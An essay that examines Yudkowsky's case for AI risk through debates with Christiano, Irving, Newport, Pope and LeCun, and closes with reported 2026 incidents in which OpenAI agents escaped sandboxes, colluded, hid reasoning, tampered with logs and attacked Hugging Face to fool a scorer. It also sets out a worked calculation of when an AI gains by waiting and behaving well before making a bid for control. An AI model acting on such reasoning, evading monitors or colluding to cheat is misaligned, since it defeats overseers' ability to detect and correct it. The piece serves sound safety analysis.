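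The result shows that people can sometimes catch a concealed aim, which counts against the idea that the weights are unreadable in principle. However, the conditions made the auditors' task easier. They knew there was something to find, the aim could be put into words, and the training data included documents describing the flaws. An aim that arose by accident would leave no such documents. Both studies also used models much weaker than today's.

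Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that reading a bad thought does not tell anybody how to remove it. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some mixture of better thoughts and thoughts that the detector misses. OpenAI researchers later saw this happen in a model that, like many now, wrote out its reasoning before answering. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how they used a second model to read this reasoning while the first cheated on programming tasks. The cheating was often easy to spot because the model had written down its plan. When the researchers penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and went on cheating.

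A company can avoid this trap by using the detector only as an alarm and never as part of the training score. But it still has to respond when the alarm sounds, and if staff retrain the model until the alarm stops, they are still selecting for models that don't set it off, only more slowly. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies plan to do much the same thing. They would watch their models closely, using interpretability among other tools, and eliminate bad behaviour as they catch it.

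### Why he would not ask an AI to solve alignment

Many researchers hope that AI will work out how to control a superintelligence, which people have not managed to do. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control one. Christiano expects better scoring and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AIs will find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion.

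Yudkowsky thinks this plan fails when people have to judge the result. To train an AI to do something well, developers need a way to score its attempts. A chess program wins or loses, and a computer can run code to see whether it works. For a theory about how to align a superintelligence, the only score available is its readers' opinion. Training on that score produces theories that readers approve of, which will be true only to the extent that readers can tell true theories from false ones.

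Patel objected that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Yudkowsky replied with a scenario in which an AI hands over an alignment plan, along with predictions about how weaker, harmless systems will behave under it. The predictions all come true. People then build a system powerful enough to kill everyone if the plan is wrong. He also pointed to his long dispute with Christiano. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the field's money and many of its researchers, had spent about ten years unable to decide which of them was right, although both were human and, as far as he knew, honest. He saw no reason why the same people would do better at judging AIs that might be lying.

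He had similarly said in the *Bankless* follow-up that spending ten times as much on alignment would not get the companies to 10% of what they needed, because nobody knew how to turn the money into the missing knowledge.

Suppose an AI writes 100 alignment plans, of which 5 would work, and a reviewer judges each plan correctly four times out of five. The reviewer will approve 4 of the good plans and 19 of the 95 bad ones, so an approved plan has only a 17% chance of working. If a second reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, checks those 23 plans, the ones both approve have a 46% chance of working. A third such reviewer raises that to 77%, and a fourth to 93%. Mediocre reviewers can do good work together as long as their errors are independent. If they all fall for the same kind of argument, the extra reviews add nothing, and an AI that has learned from human approval will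 tend to produce that kind of argument.

Cryptography shows that an institution can sometimes reach well-founded confidence in a design that no one can fully verify. Nobody can prove that a practical cipher is secure, and designers are notoriously bad at seeing the flaws in their own. When the US government wanted a new standard in 1997, it invited entries, accepted fifteen in August 1998, and let cryptographers around the world attack them for a little over two years before choosing a winner, which is still in use. But the cryptographers were attacking the real ciphers, and they could break one without harming anybody. There is no superintelligence on which to test an alignment plan, and the first real trial would carry the risk that the plan was supposed to remove.

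If people can't tell good alignment work from bad, as Yudkowsky argues, it is unclear how he knows that the existing work is inadequate. His partial answer is that finding one fatal flaw in a plan is easier than showing that the plan has none. This justifies rejecting plans in which he can point to the flaw, but it isn't a basis for estimating how likely someone is to produce a plan without one.

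### The debate with Geoffrey Irving

Scalable oversight is an attempt to improve the judges by giving them help from other AIs. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A person who doesn't understand the science can't give useful feedback on the report without another AI's help in finding its flaws.

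One such method is debate, which Irving proposed with Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) and has worked on since. Two AIs take opposite sides of a question and argue in turns before a human judge, who picks a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose an AI makes a mistake in one step of a million-step calculation. No person could check every step. In a debate, the AI defending the answer states the result it had reached halfway through. If its opponent accepts that result, the mistake must come later, and if the opponent rejects it, the mistake comes earlier. Each exchange halves the number of steps in dispute, so after twenty exchanges only one is left, which the judge checks by hand.

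Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a general version of this. With the help of two perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle a range of questions that computer scientists believe is far wider than the range with short proofs. They also ran a small experiment with an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two programs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal.

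The halving procedure works only if the honest debater knows which half contains the mistake. Irving told 80,000 Hours how this assumption failed when people played the debaters. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who had pairs of people argue over physics problems before a judge who had not seen the material. She found several ways for the dishonest side to win and changed the rules to block each one, until she found one she could not block. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but was false, and neither side could find the flaw. When the honest debater said there must be one, the other could ask where. If an argument has a hundred plausible steps and the honest debater can only guess which one is bad, the judge will find the chosen step sound 99 times out of 100.

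Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate that partly overcomes it if the right answer does not depend on very small changes in the debaters' estimates. In the summer of 2026, Irving said the field still had no good solution.

Experiments on today's models can't settle whether debate would work for a superintelligence. Irving said that accuracy decays after a couple of exchanges between models, whereas people can argue for hours and trade hundreds of points. Regardless, he expects a break at about the human level. Reed, who recorded the interview on June 29, 2026, calls this a "phase shift". He says people can usually recognise and correct bad work from a model below that level, but above it, models will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their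 successors. Irving remarked that a perfect superintelligence could probably supervise the training of its own earlier versions, but developers have to build the earlier versions first. He therefore takes only a little comfort from the decent behaviour of present models, as does Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger judged most of them to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones.

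Yudkowsky has long expected debate between AIs to fail for another reason. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that people can't safely play AIs off against each other once the AIs can reason about one another's code, because they could then cooperate as if they were a single system. The programmer George Hotz disputed this in a debate with Yudkowsky in August 2023. Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), agreed in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* that AIs will be "inscrutable weight matrices", probably forever, and called this a good thing.

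Their disagreement came down to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players both do better by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs playing it once would manage to cooperate, and Hotz thinks they would betray each other. An AI might trust another whose code it could read and prove things about, but it could not do this with an AI that consists of a mass of numbers. If so, the opacity that stops people from checking AIs would also stop AIs from conspiring against people.

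That gives less protection than it seems to. Developers often use two copies of the same model as debaters, and each copy can predict what the other will do without inspecting its weights. But if the debaters' only goal is to win, debate is not a prisoner's dilemma, because one side's win is the other's loss and they have nothing to gain from a deal. Collusion becomes possible when both have goals besides winning, and then the scheme depends on the goals it was supposed to help control.

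At ILIAD III in August 2026, Yudkowsky and Irving first listed the beliefs on which they expected to differ. They then discussed how Irving's new organisation, Resolution, hopes to make a difference, and moved on to scalable oversight. Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence is beyond present institutions and, in gustaf's transcription, "their close neighbors", so he did not expect moderate reforms to be enough either.

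Irving disagrees, but he is not confident in the companies' methods. He had told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down was already past and that none of the methods now in use definitely works at scale. He said the companies' combination of methods could succeed, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. The two men differ on whether research can produce one. Resolution's researchers want to find an obstacle that defeats one training method but not another, either by describing a future superintelligence in mathematics or by imitating some feature of it in a small experiment. They would then advise the companies on which method to use.

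This approach answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint. People can check a mathematical proof they could never have found themselves, whether or not its author was honest. But a proof is about the system described in its assumptions, and people still have to judge whether a real neural network resembles that description closely enough, which a proof checker can't do for them. Irving's case is therefore stronger for showing that a method fails, since one clear counterexample is enough, than for showing that a method is safe to use on a superintelligence.

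### AI as an alignment researcher in 2026

Researchers have now given AIs some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten of the failures they worked on, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models whose weights anyone can download. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

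This result shows that AI can contribute to alignment. Yudkowsky's argument is narrower, though, and applies to problems that are not what the title calls "well-characterized." The researchers had a measurement for every failure, so the agents could try something, see whether the number fell, and try again. That makes the work more like chess than like judging a theory. This approach will be useful for any problem that people can measure, as long as the measurement is hard to fool. The result is weak evidence about whether agents can solve problems that nobody has noticed yet or that appear only in much stronger systems.

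Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' judgment directly in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. If each pair counts once, 60% is about 55 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well nearly 4% of the time. The best of several guessers would reach that score more often, so the result is only modest evidence of skill.

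Newer models did no better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), Sarah Wang reported a November rerun in which two scored close to chance and one below it. With so few pairs, the low score may be bad luck. The lack of improvement is more informative, because models got much better at many other kinds of work between August and November. This is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument that ability grows quickly where it can be scored in training, and that judgment about research is hard to score.

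A model might also do badly at safety research without lacking the ability. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in his newsletter, *AI #194*, that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A developer can't tell from low scores alone whether a model lacks the skill or has it and doesn't use it, and the two call for different remedies.

The human score of 77% suggests that people who judge these proposals disagree with the experts' labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, which fits Yudkowsky's complaint that the field can't settle its own disputes. But the score only measures agreement with the experts, who can agree on a mistake, and a model that correctly disagreed with them would lose marks. Researchers could check the labels by carrying out both proposals in a pair and comparing the results. This is practical when a proposal concerns present models, but not when its success depends on how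 a superintelligence behaves.

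## When an AI would act on its own initiative

An AI that nobody can check might still do exactly what people ask, so Yudkowsky's case also depends on AIs acting on their own initiative. That means pursuing a goal nobody gave them or using means nobody approved. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned task shows initiative only in its means. Yudkowsky's conclusion about extinction requires an AI with goals of its own.

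Yudkowsky doesn't think every AI would act on its own initiative. When the *Bankless* hosts asked him in February 2023 how worried people should be about ChatGPT itself, he answered "Zero", saying it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong or really right.

### The conditions he names

Yudkowsky came close to listing the conditions together on *Modern Wisdom* in October 2025. He described them in stages: a machine ends up with motivations of its own, it is smarter than people and doesn't much care whether they live, and being smarter makes it very powerful. In other interviews he mentions the conditions one at a time, usually while explaining something else. The Ezra Klein quotations below come from clips that the computer scientist Cal Newport played on his podcast a couple of weeks later, in *The Case Against Superintelligence*.

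| Condition | Yudkowsky's words | Interview | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its preferences leave people out | "the thing that it most wants is not us living happily ever after" | Klein, October 2025 | Stated |
| Its thinking is coherent enough to pursue them | "some kind of strange coherence is born within the thing" | Patel, April 2023 | Stated |
| It can predict people and plan around them | "figured out all the good moves you could make" | *Bankless*, February 2023 | Stated, about a superintelligence |
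| It has some way to act in the world | "emails out some instructions" | *Bankless*, February 2023 | Inferred from a scenario |
| It expects to succeed | "not behave in a way that causes the humans to switch it off" | *Modern Wisdom*, October 2025 | Inferred |

The email goes to a laboratory that makes DNA and proteins to order, and the AI pays some gullible person to mix what arrives in the post. Yudkowsky doesn't say that an AI needs an internet connection and people who will follow its instructions, but the scenario fails without them. The last condition is also an inference. On *Modern Wisdom* he predicted that an AI would behave itself while it ran in human data centres, but would want to move to its own hardware. That behaviour makes sense if the AI is waiting until it can win. The inference also agrees with what he told Christiano in 2021, that an AI able to hide everything from its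 operators has a reason to act.

Four of the five conditions tend to arrive together as AI improves, so all five are more likely to hold at once than if they were independent. Yudkowsky told Patel that a system able to predict what he would say next must be able to do the thinking he does, which includes reflecting on himself, modelling other people and trying to persuade them. He didn't trust the "blind hope" that all this ability would go into pretending to be him. Developers give AI the means to act, because customers have little use for an agent that can't use the internet or run code. A more capable AI also has better grounds for expecting to succeed. Most of the dispute is therefore about the first condition, whether an AI would have preferences that its makers did not intend.

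### Newport: a word guesser has no intentions

Newport thinks it is a mistake to talk about an AI's preferences. He argues that a language model only predicts words and an agent only acts on those predictions. "There are no intentions. There are no plans," he says. He adds that the model has no memory, because its weights don't change between calls.

Newport applies this to an example Yudkowsky had given Klein. OpenAI tested its model o1 on security exercises in which an agent tries to break into a server and copy a particular file. In one exercise the server had never started, because the people running the test had set it up wrongly. The model scanned the network, found another opening they had left by mistake, and used it to start the server with a command that handed over the file. Yudkowsky stressed that nobody had programmed it to do this. Newport says o1 was probably producing the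 sort of text it had seen in the many web articles about what to do when such a server is down.

Newport still considers agents risky. He compares one to a golden retriever with a weed whacker strapped to its back. The dog has no plan to destroy the television, but nobody can predict where it will run, so he thinks people should be careful about which tools they give an agent.

His account of the architecture is right, but it leaves out some of the training. He describes the training after next-word prediction as a set of examples that nudge a model's tone and block certain answers. OpenAI also rewarded o1 for correct solutions, which favours output that gets results over the likely next word of a web page. An agent also has a kind of memory, because a plan the model writes at the third step is still there to read at the thirtieth. Models even do some planning within a single call. The Anthropic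 researchers who traced the Dallas example had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a rhyming couplet and found that it often chose the rhyme before starting the second line. When they swapped in a different word, the model usually wrote a line that led up to the new one.

Yudkowsky answers the charge of anthropomorphism by saying that he is describing how AI behaves. On *Modern Wisdom* he discussed chatbots that draw users into delusions. If a friend tells such a user to get some sleep, the chatbot may explain why the friend is not worth listening to. He said nobody knows whether the AI has a real preference, but seen from outside, it defends the state it has produced, "the way that a thermostat will keep the room a particular temperature". *The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues, makes the same point about chess programs, which pursue a win without any human-like desire for one. It treats solving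 a problem over a long period as essentially the same as pursuing a goal, since both involve repeatedly choosing a next step that still leads to the result.

A practical test is whether the AI finds another way when something blocks it. The o1 model did something very like this, wherever it had learned to do it, but it was trying to get a file that its testers had told it to get. The episode is good evidence that an AI can choose means nobody approved, but it is no evidence that o1 had a goal of its own. To argue that an AI would have its own goals, Yudkowsky relies on an argument about training.

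### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection "trained" human beings on a single measure, how many copies of their genes they and their relatives left behind. It produced people who like sugar, sex, friendship and their own children, rather than people who want to maximise that number, because creatures with those tastes left more copies in our ancestors' conditions. The tastes stayed the same when conditions changed, and people invented contraception and ice cream.

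The mismatch was nearly invisible while our ancestors had few options. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares imagined someone watching early humans eat. The humans would have seemed to want only the foods that kept them healthy. An observer who knew what to look for might have noticed that they were too eager for honeycomb, but the mismatch became obvious only when people were clever enough to make new foods.

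Yudkowsky told Patel in 2023 that training an AI toward a target gives it tendencies to pursue various things that correlate with that target. As the AI becomes more intelligent, these tendencies settle into some coherent set of wants. The AI then works out which future would best satisfy them, and that future is very unlikely to include people. He expects that a model trained to predict text would end up with a "weird funhouse mirror" version of wanting to predict. Even if it wanted exactly to predict text, he said, the most predictable text would not come from a world with people in it. Patel suggested that such an AI might keep people alive as a source of data. Yudkowsky replied that with nobody left to predict, it would not need the data.

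Yudkowsky agrees with the many people who assume that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant. In the *Bankless* follow-up he said the difficulty is that nobody has an obvious way to put the part of the AI that understands what people want in charge of its planning. The evolution comparison is strongest here, because biologists know precisely what natural selection favours and still use contraception like everybody else.

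The comparison with evolution doesn't imply that every imperfect goal leads to disaster, though. Suppose an AI ranks its options by some measure V while people care about U, both measures follow a bell curve, and their correlation is 0.9. An option three standard deviations above average on V will then be, on average, 2.7 standard deviations above average on U, so pushing hard for slightly the wrong thing still gets people most of what they want. The trouble starts when the correlation stops holding, as it did between sweetness and nourishment once factories made confectionery. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires a superintelligence to create options unlike anything in its training. This is plausible, since making new options is much of what intelligence is for, but we can't infer from the comparison how badly the correlation would fail.

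Patel thought people had not strayed very far from what evolution selected for, since most still want children and there are billions of us. Yudkowsky replied that wanting children is different from wanting copies of your genes. He thought many parents would accept a credible offer of a child who was healthier, cleverer and still similar to them, even if all the child's DNA was replaced with something more durable that carried none of the old genes. He thought smarter parents would be more likely to accept, while Patel thought most people would refuse. Nobody has ever made the offer, so we can't know who is right. But birth rates in rich countries are evidence for Yudkowsky's side, since most are now too low to replace the population.

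Patel also asked about breeding people to be both friendlier and more intelligent. Yudkowsky conceded that this had pitfalls but might work, because breeders, unlike AI developers, would start with minds very like our own, many of them already kind.

### Pope: the wrong comparison

Alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues in a 2023 essay, *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*, that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. (The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a point where an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its good behaviour does not.) Pope says that evolution never trained brains directly. It selected genes, the genes built a brain with certain built-in rewards, and the brain then learned from a lifetime of experience. Someone today loves ice cream because they grew up eating it and found it rewarding, not because they have an ancestral mind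 that strayed outside its training. The AI equivalent is a model that comes to want what its developers rewarded, which is neither mysterious nor hard to predict.

This is a serious objection to the honeycomb story because it changes where the unwanted taste comes from. If Pope is right, developers should look at their record of what they rewarded to find out what an AI will value. But they do not always reward what they mean to. The OpenAI model that cheated on programming tasks was rewarded for passing tests, whether or not the program worked. Pope's account predicts that such a model will learn to like passing tests. So he can also explain unintended preferences, but on his account developers have a much better chance of finding and correcting them.

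Yudkowsky's written argument from evolution, in *AGI Ruin*, is also more modest than the version Pope attacks. It presents evolution as the one known case in which a process that selected hard for a simple measure produced general intelligence, and that intelligence did not adopt the measure as its goal. One case is enough to refute the claim that a trained system must end up wanting what it was scored on, but it is far too little to support "very likely", the phrase Bensinger and colleagues use about wrong goals.

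Pope raised a second objection in an October 2023 debate with Liron Shapira, who published the transcript as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Pope said that developers had probably solved the basic problem of alignment when they learned to train models on human examples and human ratings, in the same sense that engineers in the 1960s had solved car suspension. A 1960s suspension would be unsuitable for a modern racing car, but engineers kept improving suspensions as cars got faster, and he expected alignment methods to keep pace in the same way.

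Shapira objected that ratings only work while people are competent to give them. He imagined a later model submitting a stretch of DNA for approval. The rater sees nothing wrong with it, and two days later everybody is dead. Pope replied that a model can't become that good at biology without data that separates good biology from bad, and that people could interpret at least some of the labels in that data. To write moving poetry, for instance, an AI would need examples that readers had rated, or experiments to see which of its poems made people cry. Shapira pictured a general optimiser, which takes any goal and works back to the actions that achieve it. Pope called this a bad model of intelligence. He expected current methods to work imperfectly on the superintelligences he thought likely, but well enough to avoid "complete extermination of the human race".

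Shapira replied that someone with Pope's views, surveying the Earth a million years ago, would have noted that fish train on swimming and beavers on building dams, and would have ruled out a species that goes to the Moon. Pope said he would not have made that mistake. Shapira's argument closely follows Yudkowsky's. In MIRI's transcript of the Harris interview, Yudkowsky says that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while people can look at both. On *Bankless* he added that a person might then imagine a dam shaped like a honeycomb. He said evolution never selected anybody for walking on the Moon, but the ability to learn regularities, such as the hardness of steel, carried over to a place where no human had lived.

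AlphaGo Zero fits Pope's account in one sense, because every game it learned from had a label that anyone could read, a win or a loss. But people who could read the labels could not have told it which moves were good. An AI's ability can therefore depend on data, as Pope says, and still far exceed anyone's ability to judge its individual actions.

### Why different goals would lead to the same conduct

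Yudkowsky argues that even a harmless-sounding preference left over from training could make an AI dangerous, because of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones. An AI that wants to cure a disease, one that wants paperclips and one that wants predictable text can all use more computers. Each will get less of what it wants if somebody switches it off or retrains it to want something else. So each has a reason to gather resources, stay in operation and protect its goals, even though its makers didn't train it to do so.

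Yudkowsky argues that an AI acting on its own initiative could harm people without being hostile to them. He told Klein that builders who put a skyscraper on an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. On *Modern Wisdom* he gave the example of orangutans, which most people would prefer to see thrive in the wild, although people also want palm oil plantations.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who then worked at Meta, has long rejected this argument, for a different reason from Newport's. In a debate with the historian Yuval Noah Harari arranged by Le Point, LeCun defined intelligence as the ability to perceive a situation, plan a response and act to achieve a goal. But he denies that survival or power would be among an AI's goals. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that natural selection gave animals the drives to survive and dominate,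 and that AI, which has no such history, would have those drives only if engineers built them in.

The same year, LeCun argued the point online with Stuart Russell, the textbook author, who uses the example of a robot asked to fetch coffee. Russell says the robot will resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun answered that the robot would no longer have that reason once the coffee arrived. He thought only an extraordinarily foolish designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal and no safeguards.

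Yudkowsky gives essentially Russell's answer. He expects an AI to leave human data centres because staying there makes it vulnerable, which is bad for whatever it is trying to do. Leaving would be a step in the AI's plan and would not require an evolutionary history.

LeCun is right that the reason lasts only as long as the task. A machine whose only goal was to fetch one cup of coffee would have little use for a data centre. But as Yudkowsky told Klein, companies are building AI to replace employees, whose work continues after any single task. Safeguards are a harder problem for LeCun, who favours a design in which engineers explicitly write in the machine's objectives and limits. Engineers can't do that with a language model. They can only reward behaviour that looks as if the model had those limits, so the question is again what training actually instils. LeCun's objection is therefore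 more a reason to build a different kind of AI than to feel safe about the present kind.

Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to do something, but the AI may still decide not to do it. Most people would find more money useful, but very few rob banks. They may dislike robbery itself or expect to get caught.

### When disobedience would pay

A small calculation shows how those two considerations work. It is an illustration and not Yudkowsky's own. Suppose an AI can either go on obeying or make a bid for control. Let W be the value to the AI of winning, S the value of going on obeying, L the value of trying and failing, and *p* its chance of success. A bid is worth *p*W + (1 − *p*)L on average. This is greater than S when

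*p* > (S − L)/(W − L)

With W = 100, S = 20 and L = 0, the bid pays once the chance of success passes 20%.

| W | S | L | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | −50 | 47% |
| 100 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 2% |

In the second row, developers have made failure much worse for the AI. In the third, its preferences are close to what people want from it, so obeying already gives it most of what it could get. Both changes deter it from acting on its own initiative. In the last row, it wants something vast that it could get only by taking control, so it would act even with a 2% chance of success.

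Deterrence of this kind stops working as *p* approaches 1, because an AI that is certain to win will act whenever W is even slightly greater than S. Yudkowsky is therefore not much reassured by an AI whose preferences are nearly right. To be safe beside a superintelligence, people would need it to prefer leaving them in charge even when it could take over at no risk. Such a preference is possible and is consistent with the calculation, because an AI that cares how it wins will put a low value on W. Many people, for example, would not rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it. Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about whether training can reliably instil such a preference.

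The calculation so far has only two choices, but the AI can also wait. Say its chance of success is 30% today and will be 60% in a year, with the other values as in the first row. Acting now is worth 30, which is more than obeying for ever. Waiting a year and then acting is worth 60, so the AI should wait and behave perfectly in the meantime. It has more reason to wait when its chances are improving faster.

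Waiting is also risky, because developers may retrain or replace the AI before the year is out. If the chance of that is *q*, and the AI gets nothing when it happens, waiting is worth 60 × (1 − *q*), so the AI does better to act at once if *q* is more than 50%. Companies replace their models every few months, so an AI with bad preferences might well have to act early, with a 30% chance of success, and would usually fail where people could see it. That would be very good news for anyone hoping for a warning. But if the AI expects its successor to share its preferences, it loses little by being replaced and can wait.

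Good behaviour today is therefore hard to interpret. An AI with the right preferences obeys because it wants to, but one with the wrong preferences would also obey while its chances are still poor. Suppose somebody thinks the two equally likely. If the AI with the wrong preferences never slips, a clean record leaves the odds unchanged, however long it gets. If it would give itself away in one test out of a hundred, and the tests are independent, it has about a 37% chance of passing a hundred in a row. A hundred clean tests would then cut the probability of the wrong preferences from 50% to about 27%, and five hundred would cut it to under 1%.

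Yudkowsky told Patel that the AIs of 2023 were not smart enough to have a "deep conniving actress" inside, thinking long and coherent thoughts. If so, their good behaviour was not a trick, and it may even be modest evidence that training produces decent conduct at that level of ability. He doubts whether the decency would last once the AI had better options, as with the early humans and their honeycomb. Specialists still disagree about this. Patel reports that when Kokotajlo and Erdil talked in November 2026, one of their main disagreements was over how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice" in predicting how people will be treated by later AIs that would outnumber and outthink them.

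In 2026, agents at OpenAI began "breaking loose", as Yudkowsky and colleagues put it, long before any of them had a realistic chance of winning. Such an agent has either misjudged its chances or never considered them.

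## Cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, at Anthropic and in a British government test acted on real computer systems in ways nobody had asked for. Most were taking cybersecurity tests, in which developers turn off the usual misuse filters to see how capable a model is. The cases are good evidence of what agents will do to finish a task, but weaker evidence of whether they have goals of their own.

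### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that broke into it in July were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computing environment intended to keep it off the internet and apart from other agents. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

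The test's designers unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 make up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. It describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Agents with impossible tasks sought to trick the program that would score them. They thought that private data at Hugging Face might show how the scoring worked, and about 700 of them joined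 the attack.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, took login credentials for other internal systems, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused a test application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account at a company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The trouble had started two months earlier:

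- **May 12:** An agent in training can't reach a file it needs and leaves a note asking other agents for it. Others find the note and add their own.
- **May 26:** Agents reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this at about the same time.
- **June 27:** A security alarm leads staff to the agents' messages. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop.
- **July 5:** After the agents' activity crashes a shared service, staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, and testing resumes two days later.
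- **July 11–13:** A new group of agents attacks Hugging Face, which locks them out.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **July 19–20:** Another alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents. It stops the test and tells Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI makes its role public.

Some people at OpenAI had therefore seen agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet about eight weeks before the company stopped them. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet appreciate in early July what the messages meant. The company also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody had switched them on for these tests.

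Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to pick out real warnings from routine security data. By then, a large group of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped, all at the same time, early on July 12. The investigators don't know why.

### What the agents were after

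The agents wrote mostly about getting a passing score. Within hours of first exchanging messages, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they thought the scorer would check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to fool this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

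The agents were persisting at a task they had been assigned, and their initiative was mostly in choosing how to do it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. Agents with little working time left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might teach the others about the scorer. Others urged an agent with a great deal of time left to end its run for an experiment. It eventually agreed, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

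Nobody had given these agents the goal of helping each other cheat. OpenAI believes it came from training that rewarded models for working together through an approved tool. This looks like a small example of what Yudkowsky described to Patel, a tendency that comes with the training target and then operates where the developers did not want it. Helping each other cheat is still far from preferring a world without people.

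The sacrifices also bear on Yudkowsky's argument with Hotz over whether AIs would betray one another. These agents cooperated to their own detriment, though they could not inspect each other's weights. Most ran on the same model, so the result may not extend to AIs from rival companies, but developers who use one copy of a model to check another have reason to worry.

OpenAI's review of its own training gives some support to Pope's view that a model comes to want what its developers rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the research model. The cause was therefore in the company's records, as Pope would expect, but OpenAI found it only when it investigated after the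 attack.

The behaviour also depended heavily on how OpenAI set up the agents. In preliminary experiments, the company gave models the instructions and surrounding software that its coding product uses, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of what it had been. If further experiments confirm this, ordinary users faced much less risk than the July figures suggest.

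The agents clearly planned and had means to act. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Newport's claim that "there are no plans" is hard to reconcile with several days of such delegation, even if each step was a prediction of the next word. One agent made a calculation much like the one set out earlier for an AI deciding whether to disobey. It estimated that a trick would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, so it dropped the idea. However, it was protecting its score, not considering what OpenAI would do if it found out.

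The agents were much worse at predicting how anyone would check their work. About 7% of the agents that the investigators studied altered part of the record of their actions, though only in small tests. Yet their reasoning, which anyone with the full record could read, included their plans to deceive the scorer. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, this tampering always targeted the automatic scorer. But one agent also proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a false, harmless-sounding description, though the change never took effect.

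The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The AI that summarised the false description did not make clear that the description was malicious. According to a review the investigators requested from a second AI, the first might have made the episode sound too worrying. Wijk and colleagues caught no analysis agent lying but are not confident that they would have. Their account is probably reliable on numbers and dates, which they could check in several ways, but less reliable on what the agents were trying to do.

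### Claude in the British test and on real websites

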